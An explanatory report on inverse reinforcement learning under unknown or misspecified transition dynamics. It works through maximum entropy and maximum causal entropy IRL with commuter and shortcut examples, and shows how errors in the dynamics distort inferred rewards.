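# Inverse reinforcement learning when the transition model is unknown

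## What does inverse reinforcement learning infer, and what does it need to know?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. It takes a record of what someone did, such as the routes taxi drivers chose through a city, and returns a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation and action, with higher numbers for those the driver prefers. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function written by a programmer and searches by trial and error for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible.

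To infer a reward from behaviour, an observer needs some idea of what the behaviour leads to. A man who has stood at a bus stop for twenty minutes may like standing there or may expect a bus, and an observer who doesn't know that buses stop there can't tell which. In IRL, this knowledge takes the form of a transition model, which gives the probability of each next state after each action. Standard methods assume that the learner (the algorithm that infers the reward) has the full model, but in many applications it does not.

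### The Markov decision process

Both kinds of reinforcement learning work on a Markov decision process (MDP). The definitions below follow Gleave and Toyer's *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), and the examples are about a commuter's trip to the office.

A state s is everything about the present situation that is relevant to what may happen next, such as the commuter being at the bus stop at 8:10. An action a is a choice available in that state, such as waiting or walking. The transition model T(s'|s,a), or dynamics, gives the probability of reaching state s' after taking action a in state s. For example, a commuter who waits ten more minutes might end up aboard a bus with probability 0.7. The reward r(s,a) is the number assigned to taking that action in that state, such as minus one for each minute of the commute. A discount factor γ between 0 and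 1 shrinks reward by a fixed proportion for each step of delay, so a commuter minds a wet minute now more than one later. The horizon is the number of steps before the process stops, and it may be infinite. A commuter who gives up after an hour and works from home has a horizon of sixty one-minute steps.

A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state ("wait if it is raining, otherwise walk"). A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in a single run, such as Tuesday's trip from door to door, and its return is the discounted sum of its rewards. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards under some policy: how the rest of the trip looks from the bus stop. The Q-function Q(s,a) is the same expectation with the first action fixed, which is how the rest of the trip looks to someone who starts by walking, whatever he does afterwards. The Bellman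 equation connects the two:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s'|s,a) V(s'), summed over the possible next states s'.

The commuter's choice depends on T as well as on the reward. Suppose γ is 1, the rest of the trip is worth −12 from aboard the bus and −25 from the stop ten minutes later, and walking takes 30 minutes and is worth −30. If the bus comes with probability 0.7, waiting is worth −10 + 0.7 × (−12) + 0.3 × (−25) = −25.9, so the commuter waits. If the probability is 0.2, waiting is worth −32.4, so the commuter walks, although the reward is the same.

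### The inverse problem

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) posed the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour in an MDP. It gave algorithms for two cases. In the easier one, the learner knows the demonstrator's entire policy, which specifies what the person or system being observed would do in every state. In the more realistic one, the learner has only a finite set of trajectories.

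Their test for a candidate reward is short enough to state. Suppose the reward R(s) depends on the state alone, and write a₁ for the demonstrator's action in each state. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition from the Bellman equation: the demonstrator's policy is optimal exactly when, for every state s and every alternative action a,

Σ T(s'|s,a₁) V(s') ≥ Σ T(s'|s,a) V(s').

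R(s) has dropped out because the agent collects it whichever action it takes, so each inequality compares only where the actions lead. The value function is V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix and P₁ is the table of transition probabilities under the demonstrator's policy. Each inequality is therefore linear in the unknown reward, and its coefficients come only from γ and the transition model, so a learner without T cannot test a candidate reward against them.

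Reinforcement learning usually starts with an available reward and an unfamiliar domain. *Learning From Observing Behavior* (Parr, 2024) contrasts this with learning from observation, where the reward is typically missing and the transition model "may be known". The rest of this report considers the case where it is not known.

### Why not just copy the behaviour?

A learner that only has to reproduce behaviour can use a simpler method, behavioural cloning. This treats the demonstrations as labelled examples, with the state as input and the action as label, and fits a policy to them by supervised learning. It requires no transition model. Rawat and Rust (2026), comparing IRL with economists' models of choice in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that it does not require the demonstrator's actions to be good either.

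Copying an expert's actions can fail when circumstances change. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving, where following an expert's recorded trajectory would not work because the traffic is different each time. According to the paper, the whole field of reinforcement learning presupposes that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

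Economists use inferred preferences to predict behaviour under conditions they have not observed. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied so little that past behaviour gives almost no direct evidence of what Danes would do under a lower one. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then computed behaviour under other rates. In their model, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol left most citizens better off, raised revenue and cut emissions. These results are simulated, and any mistake in the estimated preferences would affect them, but a model that only copied past behaviour could not have predicted the effects of a new tax at all. The approach also works at scale. Rawat and Rust report that Google Maps fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110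 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. In AI safety, Owain Evans and a co-author note that the computer scientist Stuart Russell, among others, has proposed IRL as a way for machines to learn human values.

All of this presumes that the learner has recovered the right reward, or one near enough.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

A reward of zero in every state is consistent with any demonstration, because it makes every policy optimal and the inequalities above hold with equality. More generally, a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal, a problem Ng and Russell called degeneracy. To address it, they proposed a heuristic that prefers the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from other policies.

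Some of the surplus is harmless. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant leaves the optimal policy alone, and so does potential shaping. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state (the potential), and add γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s'. Along a trajectory of N steps the additions cancel in pairs, and their discounted sum is

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

Only −Φ(s₀) remains if the potential Φ is zero where the process ends, or if the horizon is infinite with γ below 1 and Φ bounded. No action can change the starting state, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

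In the commuter example, suppose that γ = 1 and the bus always comes. Walking five minutes to the stop and riding the bus for fifteen gives a return of −20, while walking the whole way gives −30. Now let the stop have potential 5, and home and the office potential 0. The walk to the stop earns −5 + 5 = 0 and the bus ride earns −15 − 5 = −20, so the totals are still −20 and −30. Read at face value, the new reward describes a man who doesn't mind walking to the stop and dislikes the bus more than he did under the original reward, but his choice of route can't distinguish the two rewards because both give each route the same total.

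The cancellation happens along each trajectory separately, so it holds under any transition model. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, also proved the converse, that scaling and potential shaping are the only reward changes guaranteed to preserve optimal policies without further assumptions about the MDP. But Gleave and Toyer point out that many other rewards consistent with the demonstrations prescribe different behaviour, perhaps only in states the demonstrator never visited, and two rewards that agree under one set of dynamics can prescribe different behaviour under another.

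### Matching feature counts

Abbeel and Ng found a way to do without the exact reward, provided that it has a simple form. Describe each state and action by a list of k numbers, the features φ(s,a): minutes elapsed, changes of bus, soakings. Assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of them, r(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a), with unknown weights θ. Write μ(π) for the expected discounted sum of the features under policy π. Because expectation is linear, the weights come outside the sum:

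expected return of π = E[Σ γᵗ θ·φ(sₜ,aₜ)] = θ·μ(π).

A policy's return depends on the policy only through its expected feature counts, μ(π). If the learner's policy has the same expected counts as the demonstrator's, the two therefore have the same return for any θ. For example, if the demonstrator averages 22 minutes and 0.4 soakings a trip, any other policy with those averages is equally good under his reward, whether he counts a soaking as one lost minute or a hundred. If the counts match only approximately, differing by a vector of length at most ε, and the weight vector θ has length at most 1, the returns differ by at most ε.

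Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covers performance, but they state that their algorithm need not recover the demonstrator's true reward weights. The guarantee also depends on the features. If a commuter takes the bus because a friend rides it, features that count only minutes and soakings cannot fully express the commuter's reward, and the loss grows with the size of the part they leave out.

The demonstrator's counts are estimated directly from data by averaging over m demonstrated trajectories. Abbeel and Ng proved that m ≥ 2k/(ε(1−γ))² × log(2k/δ) is enough for a shortfall of at most ε with probability 1 − δ. This bound does not depend on the number of states, but it can still be large. With k = 64 features, γ = 0.99, δ = 0.05 and ε equal to one percent of the largest possible return, it is about ten million trajectories. Fewer may be enough, and the plot of their gridworld tests stops at 100,000.

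Abbeel and Ng's algorithm also needs feature counts for the learner's own policies. It chooses the weights under which the demonstrator beats all the policies found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, measures that policy's feature counts, and repeats until the margin is small. The demonstrations don't show what each new policy would do, so the learner must calculate the counts from T or run the policy and count. In the gridworld tests, Abbeel and Ng computed each policy with an exact solver, which requires the full model.

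### The maximum entropy principle

Matching counts doesn't determine a single policy, because many policies share the same counts. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) uses the maximum entropy principle from statistics to choose among them. This principle selects the most spread-out probability distribution that agrees with the data, which is the one with the highest entropy, −Σ p log p.

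Suppose three routes lead to the office, one over a bridge and two through town, and the only feature is the number of bridge crossings. The demonstrator crosses the bridge on half of all mornings. Matching this average gives the bridge route a probability of ½, but the other ½ could be divided between the town routes in any way, or all go to one of them. Maximum entropy gives each town route ¼, since nothing in the data favours either.

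The rule also produces a reward. When actions have certain outcomes, the distribution it selects has the form

P(τ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ),

where f(τ) is the feature count of trajectory τ and Z(θ), the partition function, is the sum of exp(θ·f) over all feasible trajectories. The weights θ act as reward weights, and a trajectory's probability grows exponentially with its reward. On the three routes the bridge has probability e^θ/(e^θ + 2). Setting this to ½ gives θ = log 2, about 0.69. Had there been a third route through town, the same mornings would have given log 3, about 1.10. The inferred taste for bridges depends on which alternatives the demonstrator turned down, and the learner can only get those from the dynamics.

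Gleave and Toyer defend the rule more formally, on the grounds that the maximum entropy choice minimises the expected log loss if an adversary may pick the true distribution from all those consistent with the data. Applying the rule to people means assuming that they usually choose well and otherwise err at random. The learner can therefore use imperfect demonstrations, which would have probability zero if people were assumed to be strictly optimal. It handles systematic errors less well. If a commuter has misread the timetable, his errors are all in the same direction, and the learner will tend to mistake them for preferences. When outcomes are random, the rule needs a further correction, maximum causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the agent's choices. Soft value iteration, a variant of dynamic programming, then computes the matching policy.

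### Four levels of access to the dynamics

"Unknown dynamics" covers several situations that differ in what the learner has access to, and a method that works in one can fail in another.

With the full model, the learner can look up T(s'|s,a) for any state and action. Ziebart and colleagues had a full model when they studied taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They used the road map, with more than 300,000 road segments as states and about 900,000 transitions at intersections as actions. They modeled the transitions as deterministic, so a driver who chose to turn into a street always ended up on it.

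With a simulator, the learner can choose any state and action and sample the next state, even if it has no table of transition probabilities. A typical simulator is a physics engine for a robot arm. An engineer can place the simulated arm in any posture, apply any force and observe the result, as often as computing resources allow.

Interaction by episodes is more restrictive because the learner must reach a state before it can observe what happens there. A real car, for example, starts where it is parked, and engineers can learn how it handles a high-speed skid only by driving it fast enough to skid.

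A learner that has only logged data cannot run experiments. Hospital records, for example, contain the treatments doctors gave and the patients' condition the next day, but the learner cannot go back and try another drug. Its success therefore depends on coverage, the extent to which the records include the states and actions that its own policies would visit.

The term "model-free" invites a misunderstanding at this point. A model-free method never writes down or estimates T, but it does not escape the dynamics. Q-learning, the standard example, repeats one update:

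Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [r(s,a) + γ max Q(s',a') − Q(s,a)],

where α is a step size and the maximum runs over the next actions a'. No transition probability appears in the formula. But s', as Rawat and Rust spell out, is a random draw from the transition probabilities for s and a, and over many updates the draws average out to the same sum over T that stands in the Bellman equation. The proof of convergence requires the learner to try every action in every state infinitely often. A simulator can come close to that, given time. A file of hospital records cannot, and a model-free method that works from the file has no draw at all for a treatment that no doctor gave.

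## Where does maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning use the transition model?

Maximum entropy IRL guesses a reward, works out how someone with that reward would behave, compares the result with the demonstrations, and adjusts the guess. It repeats these steps, and each round needs the transition model T twice, first to work out the policy and then to work out which states that policy leads to. The argument that justifies the comparison also uses T, though this is harder to see.

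*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) introduced the correction for random outcomes. The walk-through below uses this version, and the 2008 original by Ziebart and colleagues follows for comparison.

### The shortcut example

Gleave and Toyer use a decision problem, simplified from one in Ziebart's doctoral thesis, that is easy to solve by hand. A driver stands at a fork. The long road always reaches the goal, which has reward 1. The shortcut reaches the goal with probability 0.5 and otherwise ends in a ditch, which has an unknown reward r. The trip ends at the goal or in the ditch, and rewards are not discounted (γ = 1).

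Suppose that over many trips the driver takes the shortcut 20% of the time and therefore ends up in the ditch on 10% of trips. The learner is given the 50% chance that the shortcut ends in the ditch, and everything else about the problem except r. It starts from the guess r = 0.

### The backward pass

The 2010 method looks for the most random policy whose feature counts match the demonstrator's. It measures randomness by causal entropy,

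E[−Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ|sₜ)],

which adds up the uncertainty in each action given the state the agent is in when it acts.

The method enforces the matching condition by giving each feature a Lagrange multiplier, which weights any mismatch in that feature. These multipliers are the reward weights θ. For any given θ, the learner then has an ordinary planning problem, except that the policy should maximise expected reward plus causal entropy.

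In a single state this is a short calculation. The learner chooses probabilities π(a) to maximise Σ π(a)[Q(a) − log π(a)]. The best choice makes π(a) proportional to exp Q(a), and the value it achieves is log Σ exp Q(a). Applying this in every state gives soft value iteration:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s'|s,a) V(s')

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a)

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)).

The first sum runs over next states and the second over actions. The equations differ from standard value iteration only in the second line, where a log-sum-exp replaces the maximum over actions. With a finite horizon, the learner computes the values from the last step back to the first. With an infinite horizon, it repeats the calculation until the values stop changing, and they converge to a unique solution when γ is below 1.

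**The first use of T is in the Q equation**, which averages the value of the next state over everywhere the action might lead. In the example, the goal has value 1 and the ditch has value r. The long road is therefore worth 1, and the shortcut is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × r. At the first guess, r = 0, the shortcut is worth 0.5 and its probability is

exp(0.5)/(exp(1) + exp(0.5)) = 0.378.

The value at the fork is log(exp(1) + exp(0.5)), or 1.47. This is more than the reward on either road because it adds the entropy of the choice, 0.66, as a bonus to the expected reward, 0.81.

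The equations don't commit the learner to the view that people value randomness in their own choices. Rawat and Rust remark that it is not clear why people should care about the entropy of their own policy, and the economists' models they survey reach the same equations without assuming that they do. In those models the driver always takes the option he likes best, but the observer can't see some of his reasons, such as wanting to pass a friend's house that day. If these private reasons follow a particular bell-shaped distribution (the type 1 extreme value distribution), the observer sees exactly the choice probabilities above.

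The economists' version also divides Q by σ, the scale of the private reasons, before taking exponentials. The equations above set σ to 1, which fixes the unit of the inferred reward. If the driver's private reasons were twice as large, the same behaviour would imply twice the reward gap between the goal and the ditch.

### The forward pass

The learner also needs to know how often a driver with this policy would be in each state. It puts the starting probabilities in place and pushes them forward one step at a time:

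D₀(s) = the probability of starting in s

Dₜ₊₁(s') = Σ Dₜ(s) π(a|s) T(s'|s,a), summed over s and a.

Summing Dₜ(s) over time, weighted by γᵗ if there is discounting, gives the state-visitation frequencies. **Computing these frequencies is the second use of T.** Multiplying each frequency by the action probabilities and the features, then summing over states and actions, gives the policy's expected feature counts.

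At r = 0, all the probability starts at the fork. Of this, 0.622 takes the long road to the goal and 0.378 takes the shortcut. T splits the shortcut's share evenly, so 0.189 reaches the goal and 0.189 lands in the ditch. The learner therefore expects 0.189 ditch visits per trip, compared with 0.10 in the demonstrations.

Both passes need T even for actions that never appear in the demonstrations, such as a shortcut that the driver always avoids.

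### The gradient

The learner now compares the two sets of counts. The direction in which to change the weights is

gradient = (demonstrator's feature counts) − (policy's feature counts).

If the policy visits the ditch too often, the learner lowers the ditch's reward, and if it visits too rarely, the learner raises it. Only one feature matters in the example, the number of ditch visits, so the gradient at r = 0 is 0.10 − 0.189 = −0.089. The learner adds a multiple of this to r and runs both passes again. The calculation looks like this at several values of r:

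| Ditch reward r | Value of the shortcut | Probability of the shortcut | Ditch visits per trip | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.378 | 0.189 | −0.089 |
| −1 | 0.00 | 0.269 | 0.134 | −0.034 |
| −1.77 | −0.39 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0 |
| −3 | −1.00 | 0.119 | 0.060 | +0.040 |

The updates end at r = −1.77, where the policy takes the shortcut on 20% of trips. The driver's choice depends only on the gap of 2.77 between the goal and ditch rewards, because adding the same amount to both raises the value of both roads equally. Fixing the goal's reward at 1 therefore doesn't restrict which policies the model can fit.

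Using a more flexible reward function does not remove either use of T. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) replaces the weighted sum of features with a neural network that maps each state's features to its reward. The learner computes the difference in visits for each state and passes it back through the network to adjust the network's weights. The policy and the visits still come from the same two passes, and the published pseudocode lists T as an input to each.

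### What the two passes cost

One sweep of value iteration updates every state once. For each state and action, the learner sums over every possible next state, so Rawat and Rust say a sweep takes on the order of |A||S|² operations, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. A step of the forward pass involves the same combinations of state, action and next state.

With 10,000 states and four actions, a sweep takes 400 million multiplications. The number of sweeps depends on the discount factor γ, because each sweep is only guaranteed to shrink the error by a factor of γ. Cutting the error to a thousandth takes about 66 sweeps at γ = 0.9 and about 690 at γ = 0.99, where the total is about 275 billion multiplications. All of this computation produces one correction to the reward. In the shortcut example, a learner that simply adds the gradient to r each time needs more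 than a hundred corrections to come within 0.01 of the answer. Better optimisers need fewer, and a learner can start each round from the previous round's values, but it still has to solve the planning problem again for every new reward.

A sweep through the states takes far fewer operations when each action has few possible outcomes. On the Pittsburgh road map that Ziebart and colleagues used to model taxi drivers, a sweep that considered every state as a possible next state would take about 270 billion operations. Because each turn leads to exactly one road segment, about 900,000 are enough.

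This remedy is not available when the state consists of many continuous quantities. A robot arm with seven joints has seven angles and seven speeds, and a grid of only ten points for each gives 10¹⁴ states. A learner could not run the two passes over that many states even with a perfect transition model. Methods that do without a model often avoid this problem too, and for some users that is the main reason to choose them.

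### The demonstrations must follow the same model

The learner computes the demonstrator's side of the gradient by averaging the ditch visits in the data. It can calculate this average without the transition model T, but whether the average is the right quantity to compare also depends on T.

The gradient has two justifications. The learner can look for a policy whose feature counts match the demonstrator's, as above, or for the reward that makes the demonstrator's actions most probable, which is maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit a statistical model. Maximum likelihood also covers neural network rewards, where matching feature counts no longer has its original meaning. Gleave and Toyer show that the two lead to the same gradient when the reward is linear, but their proof has a condition.

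The probability of a demonstrated trajectory is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities. Its logarithm is therefore a sum, and the terms log T(s'|s,a) do not involve the reward, so the learner can drop them. T seems to have left the problem. It is still there inside the action probabilities, because (with γ = 1 for simplicity) the policy equation gives

log π(aₜ|sₜ) = r(sₜ,aₜ) + Σ T(s'|sₜ,aₜ) V(s') − V(sₜ).

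The middle term is the average value of the next state according to the model. Suppose the learner can replace it with V(sₜ₊₁), the value of the state the demonstrator actually reached. Then each V(sₜ₊₁) cancels the −V(sₜ₊₁) in the next step's equation, and the sum over the trajectory equals the total reward minus V(s₀). The derivative of the total reward with respect to the weights is the demonstrator's feature counts, and the derivative of V(s₀) is the policy's expected feature counts. Subtracting the second from the first gives the gradient used above.

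The replacement is correct on average if the demonstrator's actions lead to next states with the probabilities in T. This is the third use of the model. Gleave and Toyer add that even with the right T, the replacement is only approximate for a finite set of demonstrations, though reasonable for a large one.

With few demonstrations the approximation can be poor. Suppose the learner has data from ten trips, and the driver took the shortcut on two of them. The probability that both ended in the ditch is one in four. In that case, matching feature counts requires 0.2 ditch visits per trip, so the policy has to take the shortcut 40% of the time. This gives r = +0.19, which implies that the driver mildly likes the ditch. If both shortcuts succeeded, which is equally likely, there are no ditch visits to match, and r falls towards minus infinity. Maximum likelihood gives −1.77 in both cases, because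 it uses only the driver's choices of road and takes the probabilities of the outcomes from the transition model.

With more trips, the share of shortcuts that end in the ditch approaches one half, and this gap closes, but only if the chance in the learner's model is also one half. If the model is wrong, the two methods generally converge to different rewards, however many trips the driver makes.

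The pseudocode of Wulfmeier and colleagues defines the loss through the log probability of the demonstrator's actions and, without comment, gives the difference in state visits as its gradient. Gleave and Toyer's argument implies that this difference is the exact gradient of that loss only when the visits in the data are consistent with the transition model T.

### The 2008 formula

When outcomes are random, the 2008 version multiplies a trajectory's exponentiated reward by the probabilities of the transitions along the way. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

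P(τ) = q(τ) exp(R(τ)) / Z,

where R(τ) is the total reward of trajectory τ, and q(τ) is the probability of the starting state times T(s'|s,a) for every step. The partition function Z now adds up q(τ) exp(R(τ)), so T appears in the weight of each trajectory and, through Z, in the probability of all the others.

The choice between the long road and the shortcut has only three possible trajectories. The first results column below uses r = −1.77, the reward that the 2010 method found. The last column uses a value of r refitted under the 2008 formula so that the ditch again accounts for 10% of trips.

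| Trajectory | Weight q(τ) exp(R(τ)) at r = −1.77 | 2008 formula, r = −1.77 | Actual trips | 2008 formula, refitted, r = −0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long road, goal | 1 × 2.72 = 2.72 | 65% | 80% | 60% |
| Shortcut, goal | 0.5 × 2.72 = 1.36 | 33% | 10% | 30% |
| Shortcut, ditch | 0.5 × 0.17 = 0.085 | 2% | 10% | 10% |

At r = −1.77, the formula assigns 35% of trips to the shortcut, and 94% of those reach the goal. No driver could achieve this, because the shortcut fails half the time whatever he does. A driver who took it on 35% of trips would end up in the ditch on 17% of all trips.

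Refitting makes the inferred reward wrong as well. At r = −0.10 the ditch visits match the data, but the formula now predicts that the driver takes the shortcut on 40% of trips, twice the true figure, with a success rate of 75%. The fitted reward implies that he is almost indifferent to the ditch, even though he avoids the shortcut four times out of five. No other value of r reproduces his 20% either. As r falls towards minus infinity, the probability of the third trajectory approaches zero and the first two keep their ratio of 2 to 1, so the shortcut's share never drops below a third.

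Gleave and Toyer explain the error by moving the transition probabilities inside the exponential, which turns the weight into exp(R(τ) + log q(τ)). An unlikely outcome then has a fixed amount subtracted from its reward. For the successful shortcut this amount is log 2, about 0.69, and a high enough reward can offset the subtraction for any outcome. In reality, if a transition has probability ε, no policy can make a trajectory containing it more probable than ε, however high the reward.

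In their version of the example, the ditch has a reward of −100, so the shortcut returns −49.5 on average. They point out that the 2008 formula would still favour the shortcut if the discount factor γ were small enough. If the long road reaches the goal one step later and so earns only γ, the formula gives the successful shortcut more weight than the long road when γ is below 1 − log 2, or about 0.31, and the −100 has almost no effect on this threshold.

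### Where the optimism comes from

According to Snoswell and colleagues, the original argument for using the formula when outcomes are random is heuristic, and they give a proper derivation. Among all distributions over trajectories that match the demonstrator's feature counts, the formula gives the one closest to q, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expected value of log(P(τ)/q(τ)). They interpret the method as finding the behaviour that agrees best with the dynamics.

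The derivation is sound, but the distribution that agrees best with the dynamics can still violate them, because the search covers every distribution on trajectories, including those that make a coin land heads more often when heads pays better. The 2010 method is the 2008 method with the added requirement that the trajectories come from some policy acting under T. P(τ) is then q(τ) times the action probabilities, so q cancels from the ratio and the divergence becomes the expected value of Σ log π(aₜ|sₜ). Without discounting, this is minus the causal entropy, so minimising the divergence maximises the causal entropy.

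The two versions can also be compared in a single step of planning. Snoswell and colleagues compute the 2008 distribution with two recursions, one adding up the weights of partial trajectories from the start and the other from the end, with T in both. Taking logarithms of the recursion from the end gives, without discounting,

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + log Σ T(s'|s,a) exp V(s'),

where soft value iteration has Σ T(s'|s,a) V(s'). The 2008 version averages the exponentials of the next values and then takes the logarithm, so the best outcomes dominate. At r = −1.77 this makes the shortcut worth +0.37, whereas its plain average is −0.39. The logarithm of an average of exponentials is never below the plain average, and the excess is roughly half the variance of the next values when that variance is small. The 2008 formula therefore always errs on the side of risk, and errs most where the stakes are highest.

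When the dynamics are deterministic, the sum has only one term, so the log and exp cancel. Both versions then give r(s,a) + V(s'), and the optimism disappears. If the shortcut always ended in the ditch, for example, the driver would choose between a trip worth 1 and a trip worth r, and both methods would infer r = −0.39 from his taking the shortcut 20% of the time. Treating outcomes as things he can choose is correct here, because picking a road also picks the outcome. The road network in the 2008 taxi study is deterministic.

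Snoswell and colleagues also found that the 2008 method's published procedure for computing state visits was only approximate, which its authors confirmed to them. Implementations available online had largely copied it. Snoswell and colleagues use two recursions that compute the visits exactly, and in their experiments this improved the learned rewards. The recursions take on the order of |S|²|A|L² operations, where L is the length of the longest demonstration. Listing every trajectory would take far more, since four actions and 50 steps already allow about 10³⁰ action sequences. Padding shorter demonstrations with visits to a dummy state until all have the same length reduces L² to L. The recursions don't remove the optimism, because they compute the 2008 distribution exactly.

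Determinism also simplifies the partition function. If the starting state is fixed, Gleave and Toyer show that Z equals exp V(s₀), so solving the planning problem once gives the constant for every trajectory. The probability of a feasible trajectory is then exp(R(τ))/Z, which contains no transition probabilities. A learner without T can evaluate the numerator for any trajectory it has seen, but it cannot compute Z directly. Because Z is a sum over trajectories, it can be estimated from samples, and several methods for unknown dynamics therefore start from this formula. These methods also assume determinism, so they can go wrong in the same way as the 2008 method where outcomes are random.

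## When is the transition model really known, and what does a wrong one do?

A learner can treat the transition model as known if the chosen action determines what happens next, as when a driver turns into a street or a writer types a word. In most other settings the learner has only an estimate of the dynamics, and errors in that estimate cause errors in the inferred reward.

### Road networks

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) treats roads the same way as the Pittsburgh taxi study to model route preferences, but on a worldwide network of about 200 million states.

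Because every turn has one result, a standard shortest-path algorithm can find the best route from any segment to the destination. Barnes and colleagues start from the values of these routes and run only a few steps of soft value iteration. In effect, this assumes that drivers weigh all the options for the next few turns and then take the best route from there. With ten steps, the method gave the most accurate routes in their tests and trained 70 percent faster than MaxEnt IRL. The final model still took 1.4 years of GPU time, spread over a large cluster.

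The reported improvement of 16 to 24 percent is relative to a hand-tuned system that picked the fastest route after adding penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. That system's suggestion matched the driver's route exactly on 42.8 percent of car trips worldwide, and the learned reward raised this to 49.6 percent. The 24 percent improvement is for mopeds and scooters in nine test cities, where exact matches rose from 44.8 to 55.6 percent. Most of the gain came from learning a detailed reward rather than from the new algorithm. In the same nine cities, the older MaxEnt method with an equally detailed reward came within half a percent of the new algorithm for cars.

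Errors in the map can end up in the learned reward. In Nottingham, the data marked a popular road as private because it has a gate, although the gate is never closed, so the road carried a heavy penalty. Drivers used it anyway, and the learner gave the gated segment a large positive reward to offset the penalty. This is the right correction for recommending routes, but it doesn't show that drivers prefer gated roads. If the map had left the road out altogether, no reward could have made up for it, because the model only allows turns that are on the map.

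Traffic is less predictable than the road layout. Barnes and colleagues include it in the reward as a travel time for each road segment, predicted from past traffic. The prediction doesn't change with conditions on the day, a limit they attribute to engineering constraints. If a driver leaves the motorway because of an accident that morning, the algorithm may therefore infer that the driver dislikes motorways.

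### Text generation

Text generation fits the assumption even better. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is that text plus the token. A learner that infers a reward from human writing therefore knows T exactly, and the 2008 formula is not optimistic here.

As with the robot arm, knowing T doesn't make the two passes feasible. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens, so the learner has to work from samples. Samples are easy to get because the learner has a perfect simulator and can continue any text.

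This stops being true once part of the text comes from somewhere else. If a language model sends a query to a search engine, the next state includes the results, and if it asks a customer a question, the next state includes the reply. The transition model then has to predict how customers behave. Suppose human support staff rarely ask customers for their order number because few customers can find it. A learner whose transition model assumes that every customer has it at hand will infer that the staff dislike asking.

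### The shortcut with the wrong odds

The shortcut example shows how large this kind of error can be. The driver takes the shortcut on 20 percent of trips and, since it fails half the time, ends up in the ditch on 10 percent. A learner with the right odds infers a ditch reward of −1.77. Suppose instead the learner believes the shortcut succeeds 90 percent of the time.

Fitting the driver's choices is a matter of one equation. Taking the long road four times as often as the shortcut means that it is worth log 4, or about 1.39, more to him. If q is the chance of the ditch that the learner believes in, the shortcut is worth (1 − q) + qr, and setting this to 1 − log 4 gives

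r = 1 − log 4 / q.

With q = 0.5 this is −1.77, and with q = 0.1 it is −12.9. Under the learner's model, the road the driver avoids is fairly safe, so the only remaining explanation for his choice is an extreme aversion to ditches.

Matching the ditch visits gives a very different reward. The driver ends up in the ditch on 10 percent of trips, and in the learner's model that rate requires taking the shortcut every time. The gradient therefore keeps pushing r up without limit to make the shortcut certain. Feature matching then implies that the driver wants to end up in the ditch, whereas maximum likelihood implies the opposite.

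The table gives both answers for other beliefs. The driver's behaviour is the same in every row.

| Believed chance of the ditch | r from the driver's choices | r from matching ditch visits |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | −0.73 | −1.43 |
| 50% (correct) | −1.77 | −1.77 |
| 30% | −3.62 | −1.31 |
| 20% | −5.93 | +1.00 |
| 10% | −12.9 | grows without limit |
| 5% | −26.7 | no policy matches |

If the learner believes the shortcut fails 20 percent of the time, matching the visits means taking it on half of all trips, so the ditch must have the same reward as the goal. If it believes the failure rate is 5 percent, even a driver who always took the shortcut would not reach the ditch often enough to match the visits. If it believes the shortcut never fails, the ditch's reward r drops out of the calculation, so both roads are worth 1 and the learner predicts an even split.

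The mistake can be detected from the outcomes but not from the driver's choices. With r = −12.9 and an assumed 10 percent chance of the ditch, the learner correctly predicts that he takes the shortcut on 20 percent of trips. However, it predicts two ditch visits in a hundred trips, while the data contain ten.

The error does harm when someone uses the inferred reward with more accurate odds. Suppose a navigation system uses r = −12.9 and is then given the true odds. It now calculates that avoiding the shortcut is worth 6.9, so it would send the driver over a toll road that costs him 5, even though avoiding the shortcut is worth only 1.4 to him. The errors in the reward and the odds cancelled out in the original model, but correcting only the odds exposes the error in the reward. The learner needs the odds the driver acted on, so even a learner who knows the road perfectly has the same problem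 if the driver's beliefs are mistaken.

### How much performance a mismatch can cost

A learner may also know its own dynamics and be wrong only about the demonstrator's. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that learns from demonstrations on a car with different technical characteristics. The learner uses maximum causal entropy IRL to match the demonstrator's state-visitation frequencies in its own environment. The reward depends only on states, because the right action for reaching a goal changes with the dynamics.

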